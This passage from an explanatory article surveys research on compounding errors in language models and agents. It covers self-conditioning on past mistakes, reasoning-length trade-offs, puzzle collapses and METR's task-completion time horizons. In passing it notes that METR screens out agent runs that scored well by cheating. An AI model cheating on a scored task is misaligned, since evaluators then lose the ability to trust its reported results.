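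Small errors can compound even in a physical system where disturbances die away quickly, both when the program does nothing and when the expert is in control. In the proof, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's actions keep its own system steady but would destabilize the other. A program that did nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't be copying the expert. If it does copy the expert, its small errors compound in at least one of the two systems.

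The theorem applies when the program learns only from demonstrations, without information about how the system responds to its actions. The program's policy must also be smooth and depend only on the current state, and any random noise it adds must be of the same kind everywhere. Several techniques popular in robotics break one of these conditions. With action chunking, a robot commits to several actions at a time, and with a diffusion policy, the randomness varies with the situation. In a simulation that Simchowitz and colleagues built to be hard, ordinary imitation accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions did better still.

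Imitation also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on the result by studying chunking and broader data as remedies. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that no method of learning from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth in errors if the system is unstable, meaning that disturbances grow when nobody corrects them.

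Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens, so this theorem doesn't cover them. For such choices, earlier theory shows that error grows no faster than a power of the task's length, such as its square.

### Language models and their own text

A language model's first stage of training is also imitation, in which it learns to predict each next token of text written by people. When it answers, it has to continue its own text instead. Later training on its own attempts narrows this gap, somewhat as DAgger does, though the model usually learns from a score rather than an expert's corrections.

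*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press et al., 2023) gives an early example from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both models often answered the paper's three sets of questions wrongly, then explained their answer with at least one false claim. When asked separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. So the models usually had the knowledge to reject what they had written, but once they had given an answer, they went on to justify it. Both models are now long out of date, and models that reason before answering don't commit to an answer so early.

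Sinha and colleagues designed their 2025 experiments to rule out poor planning and missing knowledge as causes of failure. The prompt includes a dictionary that gives a whole number between −99 and 99 for each of 100 common words. In the basic version, the model receives one word per turn, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. Because the words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, the model only has to carry out the steps.

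All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet when Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), had to answer without reasoning first, it made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Under the multiplication rule, its error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or add two of them. The errors came from doing both while keeping a running total.

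In each of two model families, larger models kept going for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones had done equally well on the first step. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may contain redundant internal circuits that average out errors.

### Planting errors in the history

Sinha and colleagues also measured how often a model updated its total correctly at each turn, whether or not the total it started from was right. This measure doesn't count an old mistake again at every later turn, but accuracy still fell as the run went on. Either the growing length of the text or the models' own earlier mistakes made new mistakes more likely.

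To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers named self-conditioning.

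Larger models largely overcame the first effect but not the second. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and another model with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still got worse as the researchers added errors to that history. Sinha and colleagues think the cause may be the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, since a model that continues patterns well would also continue a pattern of mistakes.

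In this experiment, the effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that had learned through trial and error to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers, and the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so old mistakes were less able to influence new ones. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step was not enough, as Gemma 3 models still got worse when the history contained faulty reasoning.

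Two simpler remedies had mixed results. Asking models to recheck the running total at each turn helped Gemma 3 early on, but the checks filled the available context and accuracy later collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, because fewer of its mistakes remained in the context. Dropping older turns is easy when the latest total contains everything the model needs, but many tasks depend on details from much earlier.

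In a separate test, the researchers gave each model a list of words all at once and looked for the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even large models could add no more than six words. Among models that reasoned first, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If the multiplication rule held, GPT-5's result would correspond to an error rate of about 0.01% per step. These were the leading models of 2025, and adding a list is unusually simple, so the figures are more useful for comparing those models than for estimating how long an agent can work today.

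### What self-conditioning does to the arithmetic

Self-conditioning affects a run only after the model's first error, because until then its history contains no errors. Something else must therefore have started Qwen3-32B's failures within 15 turns.

Suppose a model has a 1% error rate per step until it makes an error, and a 10% rate from then on. Over 100 steps, its chance of making no errors is still 37%, but it makes 4.3 errors on average, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed at 1%. A tester who divided those errors by the number of steps would get an error rate of 4.3%, and would then predict from the multiplication rule that only about 1% of runs would be error-free. That prediction is too low because the extra errors all fall in runs that have already gone wrong.

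### Does thinking solve the problem?

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that models that think before answering can still be misled by mistakes they are shown. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. The wrong solutions came from open models that did well on the same set of problems. The table gives results for 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, which the researchers chose because those open models solved them on some attempts but not others.

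| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 49% | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 21% | 25% |

Most open models lost between 10 and 20 percentage points of accuracy on the mathematics tests, while the strongest commercial models lost little. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. In attempts where the models correctly rejected the draft on their own, two Nemotron models recovered most or all of their usual accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly.

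Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of models' solutions to a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Attempts made with a wrong draft resembled that draft more closely than attempts made without one, so the models had kept part of its approach even in attempts meant to replace it.

The two experiments' results probably differ because the models had to read different things. In the running-total task, a thinking model could ignore its old answers and work from the words and their numbers. Cheng and colleagues instead asked models to examine a wrong solution to the problem they were about to solve. Reasoning seems to protect a model when it can start over, but less so when it has to work through faulty material. Whether a model corrects mistakes within its own reasoning is a separate question, because it writes both the mistake and the correction in one continuous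 chain.

Several other 2026 studies suggest that models often copy the mistake itself. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered difficult multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers in the conversation. When they chose wrongly, they repeated one of those answers more than 75% of the time. With four options, a wrong answer picked at random would match a single earlier mistake a third of the time. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even an incorrect one.

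*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that six small models, of at most 1.7 billion parameters each, became more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. Most of the increase came from having the call in the context, and a smaller part came from the message marking it as a failure.

Seeing an earlier mistake seems to do harm beyond making the text longer. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), the success rate of small programming models fell by 6.1 points when they were shown their own failed program, but didn't fall when they were shown a similar amount of working code from other tasks. A model with 7 billion parameters was no worse off for seeing its failed program. Larger models can still repeat their mistakes, though. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives examples of GPT-5.2 carrying over errors from its earlier replies, but these examples don't show how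 often this happens.

### One error carried forward

A run can also stay wrong without any new mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a numbered ledger without reasoning first. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of its recorded counts by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one to the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

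Each of those later steps would be correct by Sinha and colleagues' measure, since the model added one to the number it had, but every one of those lines in the ledger would be wrong. Irrelevant text before each step also caused at least one counting error in every run, although the model handled the rest of each record about as well as before.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, show that a model can carry exact values through many more steps under the right conditions. They had GPT-OSS-120B use 196 tool calls to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a short code. The model had to pass four large numbers from call to call, and an error in any of them would make the final code wrong. With one provider, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes (62%) were correct. If 1% of calls had introduced an error, about 14% would have been correct.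 Another 71 runs produced no code because they looped, stopped early or were development runs that the researchers aborted, so only 20% of all the runs they started succeeded.

The model usually failed early when Pai and Xian removed its earlier reasoning from its context. Removing old text had helped in the running-total task by hiding past mistakes, but here the model needed its earlier reasoning to continue.

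### Mistakes in an agent's history

An agent's history contains its failed actions and the error messages they produced. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents reused a faulty plan, belief or other information in 74 of 95 failed runs. These figures don't show how many of the runs would have succeeded without the first mistake, because hard tasks cause both errors and failure.

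*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to compare clean runs with error-filled ones. In ordinary ALFWorld runs, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40% of the time when its history contained no failed actions, and 7% of the time when failed actions and their error messages made up at least two-fifths of it. The researchers then stopped runs partway, added one to three failed actions to the history, and let the agent continue from the same situation with the same number of actions left. Success fell by 4 to 9 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered success, and the failed actions lowered it by only 1.9 to 3.8 points more. A few extra failures in the history therefore do reduce success, but they account for only a small part of the gap between clean and error-filled runs.

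In the same experiment, deleting a single failure from the history raised success by about two points. But those failed actions had changed nothing outside the text. If an agent has saved the wrong value in a database, deleting the record of that action would still leave the wrong value there.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 by having each take over a task in which another agent had already saved a wrong value. The models got 66% of the remaining items right when a note identified the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note contained no useful information. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value, accuracy on the remaining items fell from 50% to 44%, even though the models could now see that value.

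They also varied the outside world while keeping the history the same. On a test of everyday apps, when a change hadn't been made, a message reporting that it had succeeded lowered the completion rate to 28%, from 45% with a failure message. When the change had been made, the success message raised the rate to 49%, from 38% with a failure message.

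## Do longer chains of thought gather errors or repair them?

A longer chain of thought can make a model's answer better or worse. A mistake in one step can cause mistakes in later steps, but writing out the reasoning also divides a hard question into easier ones and gives the model a chance to find a mistake before it answers.

A wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong final answer, because the model may correct the step later or never rely on it. Some of the studies below count wrong steps and others count wrong answers, and the same model can seem much more error-prone by one count than by the other.

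### Smaller steps, but more of them

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, describe the trade-off using a long sum. The sum contains T additions, and the model does it in N steps of T/N additions each. At each step the model must write down the right part of the sum and then work out its value. If it writes down the wrong part with probability σ and gets the value wrong with probability E, the chance of a right final answer is

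A(N) = α × [(1−E)(1−σ)]^N,

where α is a constant. This is the multiplication rule, except that the error rate now depends on the size of the steps. Adding steps raises the exponent, which lowers accuracy, but it also leaves less work in each step, which lowers E.

In the simplest version of the model, E is proportional to the number of additions in a step. Halving the step size then halves E but doubles the number of steps, so the average number of wrong values stays the same and splitting the sum usually helps little. The general version also covers cases where E rises faster. Suppose a sum has 24 additions, σ is 1%, and E grows with the square of the number of additions in a step. A weaker model gets 0.1% of single additions wrong, and a stronger one makes a quarter as many errors on steps of any given size.

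| Steps | Additions per step | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 42% | 85% |
| 2 | 12 | 72% | 91% |
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 93% |
| 8 | 3 | 86% | 91% |
| 12 | 2 | 84% | 88% |
| 24 | 1 | 77% | 78% |

Both models' accuracy rises and then falls as the chain gets longer. The weaker model does best with eight steps and the stronger one with four, because the stronger model can do more in each step. Wu and colleagues prove that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable and longer as tasks become harder.

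They also trained small models to do such sums in a set number of steps. On sums with 24 additions, one model was right 96% of the time with five steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Because the researchers controlled the length, this is good evidence that extra steps can themselves lower accuracy. When they rewarded the model for right answers without fixing the length, it came to use five steps.

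Results for ordinary language models follow the same pattern but are harder to interpret. On difficult competition problems, the solution length with the highest accuracy fell from 14 steps for the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to four for the one with 72 billion. The largest model's longest solutions scored up to 40 percentage points below those of the best length, though picking the best length after seeing the scores probably exaggerates the gap. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the shortest of several attempts at the same question scored up to 34.5 points higher than the longest. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that accuracy on a given question first rose with length and then declined.

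When the model chooses the length, a long chain may be a symptom of trouble, as a long agent run may be. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, a post on the blog arxiviq, describes a study of ten reasoning models that measured the share of steps in lines of reasoning the model later abandoned. That share predicted whether the answer was right better than length did.

Wu and colleagues' formula has no separate term for repair. They treat checking and backtracking as further ways of dividing a task, so the formula can't show how much a model gains by correcting an earlier line.

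### Multiplication before reasoning models

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which predates models that reason at length, showed how errors spread through a written calculation. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. Accuracy fell to almost zero on larger numbers. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it had practised but failed at larger ones, and training it on fully written-out working didn't solve this.

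To locate the errors, the researchers drew each calculation as a graph linking every number to the earlier ones it depends on. Nearly all the numbers in the first layers were correct, but the share fell steeply towards zero in deeper layers. A wrong number usually came from correct arithmetic on a wrong input rather than from a new mistake.

Yet when the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size its training had not covered, 82.3% of its correct answers came with at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised common products. If so, it reached those answers without using the working. A right answer after a wrong step therefore doesn't always show self-correction.

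The paper also contains a proof that errors grow with the depth of a problem, meaning the number of operations that must follow one another. Let s_n be the chance that the result is right after n operations. A right result stays right with probability 1−ε, and a wrong one becomes right with probability at most c. So

s_n ≤ (1−ε)s_{n−1} + c(1−s_{n−1}),

and as n grows, this upper limit approaches c/(c+ε).

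The same arithmetic applies to the earlier system that leaves the track and returns to it, where an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 10% gave 91%. If the recovery rate is only 0.01%, accuracy on deep problems can't stay above about 1%. The proof predicts near-certain failure only if recovery is much rarer than error. Dziri and colleagues argue that it is, because a wrong number rarely leads to the right product by chance. That is reasonable if a model only calculates forwards, but one that rereads its working and fixes mistakes doesn't depend on chance to recover.

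Language models still have trouble with multiplication. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) points out that each digit of a product depends on many pairs of digits and on the carries from earlier columns. Standard training doesn't teach a model to use all of them, but training it to do the intermediate steps internally does. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits strongly predicted accuracy. This measure is 36 for two three-digit numbers without zeros and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros.

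Reasoning models can nevertheless do far longer calculations than the models of 2023. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 usually got sums of more than 2,000 numbers right. Long additions are easier than long multiplications, so the results aren't directly comparable. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* tested eight reasoning models on addition and multiplication problems with numbers of up to ten digits. Some models with similar first-attempt scores differed greatly in how many problems they solved at least once in repeated attempts.

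### The collapse on long puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made larger or smaller. One was the Towers of Hanoi. In another, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and most could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Every model's accuracy fell to near zero once the puzzles were large enough. In the Towers of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

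The researchers also compared two of the models with versions that answered without reasoning first. The versions without reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed on large ones.

Whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired its errors or got stuck with them depended on the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, it often found the right solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and reached the right one later, so the extra length allowed it to recover. On hard puzzles, it often settled on a wrong solution early and used up the rest of its reasoning without finding a right one.

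Part of the collapse follows from the way the puzzle grows. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of attempts with eight disks, which take at least 255 moves. Under the multiplication rule, that corresponds to an error rate of about 0.7% per move. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the success rate:

| Disks | Moves | Success at a fixed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
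| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Plotted against the number of disks, these figures look like a sudden loss of ability, even though every move is as reliable as before.

But a fixed error rate doesn't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If every move carried the same risk, the number of disks wouldn't affect when the first error came. The same model could produce only about four valid moves in the river puzzle, even though the version with three pairs takes just 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of that puzzle in training. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left.

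### What the reply explained

Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were at fault. At about ten tokens per move, a full list of moves for the Towers of Hanoi with 13 disks would not fit within 64,000 tokens. When someone else repeated the experiment, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. Some of the river puzzles were impossible because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. When Lawsen asked several models for a program to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials.

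The objection about impossible puzzles was right. In their later version, the Apple researchers leave out river puzzles with six or more pairs and Towers of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They note that models mostly failed the river puzzle starting at three pairs, when it can still be solved.

The argument about output limits explains less. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, well below the limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short. But with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that was only shortening its answer would have left moves out rather than made a wrong one so early. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, which no answer reached, and concluded that running out of tokens was not the main cause of failure.

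In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Towers of Hanoi at a time, with each request starting from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often cycling through legal moves without getting closer to a solution.

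The model did much better on river puzzles that had a solution. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that held four, which took up to 200 moves, but struggled with five pairs in a boat that held three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain that the smaller puzzle has very few valid solutions, so almost any mistake ruins the attempt. They ran only ten trials of each puzzle on one model, but the contrast is large enough to show that length alone doesn't determine difficulty.

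The Apple result now shows only that leading models of mid-2025 couldn't reliably write out a few hundred exact moves. They failed even when the prompt gave them the method, and they could write a program that used it, so their problem was carrying it out. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) again reports sharp collapses, on nine kinds of puzzle, but most of the models it tested also date from 2025. Meyerson and colleagues later built a system that solved a million-move version of one of the Apple puzzles by combining many model calls, so the limit doesn't apply to language models in general.

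These puzzles are also unusually strict, because a single illegal move in the final list makes the whole answer wrong. Repair helps only if the model finds the mistake while it is still reasoning. In most mathematics problems, the grader checks only the result, so a false line in the working does no harm if the model corrects it.

### How models learn to go back

Reinforcement learning gives reasoning models much of their habit of checking their work. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. Shojaee and colleagues name DeepSeek-R1 as a notable open example of this method.

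When the reward depends only on the final answer, a chain of thought with a corrected error gets the same reward as one with no errors, while an uncorrected error usually means no reward. Training therefore favours habits such as checking a result or returning to an earlier line of reasoning, provided that they lead to more right answers. The model can learn these habits without anyone grading each step.

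However, such a reward doesn't show where an error occurred. Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, describe it as indirect guidance for finding and repairing mistakes, and cite studies in which models that became better at solving tasks didn't automatically become better at checking their own work. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude in their survey that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning unless the model gets outside information, such as the result of running a program.

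Li and Cai also measured how often a model recovered without help. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as an agent on BFCL-v3, which tests tool calls over several turns, and τ²-Bench, which tests long conversations with a user. GPT-5.6 Terra identified each wrong step and judged whether the agent later repaired it.

| Measure | BFCL-v3 | τ²-Bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79% | 96% | 84% |
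| Steps that were wrong | 16% | 29% | 19% |
| Wrong steps later repaired | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Runs with errors in which the agent repaired all of them | 18% | 3% | 14% |

If an agent repairs 19% of its errors, the rest are fatal, and errors are independent, it can take on tasks only about 23% longer with the same chance of success. Larger models may recover more often, but mistakes in an agent's actions can be harder to undo than mistakes in reasoning.

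Models also seem to handle errors from outside sources better than their own. In ReflecTool-Bench, a test cited by Li and Cai, agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own mistakes than at recognising mistakes from an outside source. One likely reason is that whatever led a model to make a mistake also affects how it checks its work.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs by five models, including GPT-5. Even the successful runs contained wrong steps.

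| Test | Wrong steps in successful runs | Wrong steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 14% | 65% |
| GAIA | 12% | 63% |
| BFCL | 4% | 32% |
| τ²-Bench | 8% | 48% |

Successful runs on τ²-Bench averaged 12.6 steps, of which about one was wrong. If every wrong step were fatal, many of these runs would have failed. The figures for failed runs are high partly because, after a mistake, the labellers marked every later step that depended on it as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated.

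Step accuracy can also make a model look better than it is. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five models but a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to stop early on hard tasks, before it could make many more mistakes.

### When more reasoning makes answers worse

More reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found tasks on which accuracy fell steadily as models reasoned for longer. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) summarises that finding and says it applied especially to easily distracted models. A longer chain gives such a model more chances to bring in an irrelevant detail.

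*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found a similar problem in questions about what other people know or believe. Wrong answers were more common when models reasoned for longer, partly because ambiguous questions led them to search in many directions and "correct" themselves when they shouldn't have. Limiting reasoning tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that the extra reasoning caused some of the errors and wasn't only a sign of harder questions.

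*TuringSpace* (2026) tested four models from late 2026 and found that longer reasoning helped some but not others. The models attempted 125 interactive visual puzzles, modelled on the checks that websites use to tell people from programs, at every available level of reasoning effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 29.6% and 33.6% at every level. Because the study set the level of effort, these results are better evidence of the effect of extra reasoning than comparisons between chains that happened to be short or long.

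The study also compared ten models at medium effort. The stronger models didn't reason more overall, but they spent more of their reasoning on hard tasks, while the weaker ones reasoned almost as long on easy tasks as on hard ones. This fits Wu and colleagues' result that the best length depends on both the task and the model. But it may not always be possible to find that length. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) found no clear best length on the hardest math competition problems, although lengthening the reasoning could still lower accuracy.

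## How does agents' success fall as tasks get longer?

Researchers can count the steps in a puzzle or a long sum, but not the steps it will take to find a fault in a program, so they usually measure the length of such a task by how long a person needs to do it. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tested models released since 2019 this way. It found that agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and that the length of task they can manage has grown very quickly. The results show less clearly how much of the failure comes from errors adding up, because a task can take a person a long time without having many steps.

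### How METR finds a time horizon

METR first times people on its tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They work on self-contained tasks that a program can score, such as writing a function or training a classifier. About four people typically try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to Nguyen and Fithian's (2026) reanalysis of METR's data, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of the 228 tasks they studied, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

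An agent then attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people. METR checks for runs in which the agent got a good score by cheating, and counts each run as a success or a failure. It fits a logistic curve to the results, in which p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes:

ln(p / (1−p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The number α reflects how capable the agent is, and β reflects how fast its success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the human time t multiplies the odds of success by e^(−β). The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The log-odds of success are zero at that point, so t = 2^(α/β).

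An agent with α = 4.94 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2^(4.94/0.6), or about 300 minutes. Its predicted chance of success is 65% on a task half that long and 35% on one twice as long. Setting p to 0.8 makes the left side 1.39 and gives an 80% horizon of about one hour, a fifth of the 50% horizon. METR reports the 50% and 80% horizons but not a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

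AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, discusses Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR expects the model to succeed about half the time on tasks from this collection that take a person that long. This doesn't mean the model can work unattended for nearly five hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are also new to each project, so someone who already knew the code would probably finish sooner.

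METR doesn't count a task as long if its length comes only from repetition. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. This definition excludes the kind of job that best fits the multiplication rule. An agent that solved 99% of such problems would almost never get all thousand right, but its time horizon wouldn't reflect that.

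### From minutes to a working week

When METR published its first estimates in March 2025, the horizon of the leading models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

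The faster growth came from changing the tasks, not the models. On the new collection of tasks, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The table gives the new estimates for five models and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
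| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Cotra, who works at METR, reports the figure for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) but doesn't take the exact number literally. Cotra explains that the collection has few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks. The best models were also solving most of the collection, so there were too few failures to estimate well where success drops to 50%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the collection as nearly saturated by February, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

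METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

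In January, Cotra's middle forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40. If a working week is 40 hours, the models reached 40 hours before the year was over. However, most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the earlier figures in minutes and hours.

### Work that no program can score

Agents can often check their own work on METR's original tasks, for instance by running their code and reading the error messages. The November update added tasks that depend on judgment and don't give such quick feedback. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations in one of these tasks, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments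 and did worse than people.

Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". METR had only a few such tasks, so it can't yet predict how fast models will improve at them.

A model could fail at these tasks without making a long chain of small errors. If the idea behind its plan is poor, it could carry out every step correctly and still produce an evaluation that nobody wants. The lack of feedback may also make ordinary errors more damaging, since the agent is less likely to find and fix them.

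Ordinary work inside AI companies also seems much harder for agents than METR's scored tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with the horizons expected for the same models on METR's scale, based on a general index of AI ability. At 80% success, the expected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google, so the expected horizons are about nine hours and six hours.

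Naam takes the gap as evidence that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do at work. The gap is good evidence against applying METR's numbers directly to other work, and METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. But a short 80% horizon can have causes other than errors building up. If 15% of real tasks fail whatever their length, perhaps because the agent lacks information that a colleague would have, the agent with a five-hour 50% horizon must succeed on 94% of the other tasks to succeed on 80% overall. Its 80% horizon then falls from one hour to 12 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only from five hours to 3.3.

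### Is a long task long, or just hard?

The time a task takes a person increases with both the number of steps and the difficulty of each step. Suppose two tasks each take an expert two hours. One consists of 69 small edits, and an agent has a 1% chance of getting each edit wrong. In the other, nearly all the time goes into finding the cause of a single fault, and the agent succeeds at this in half its attempts. The agent has a 50% chance of completing each task, but small errors add up only in the first. If longer tasks also tend to contain harder problems, METR's curve would slope downwards even for an agent that never made a careless mistake.

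An agent may not take the same steps as a person. METR reports that agents usually need fewer actions, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would need repeated attempts. An agent can therefore have many more chances to go wrong on one task than on another that takes a person just as long.

METR looked at repeated runs of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon at the time was 2 hours and 17 minutes. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of success on every run of every two-hour task, six runs of a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time.

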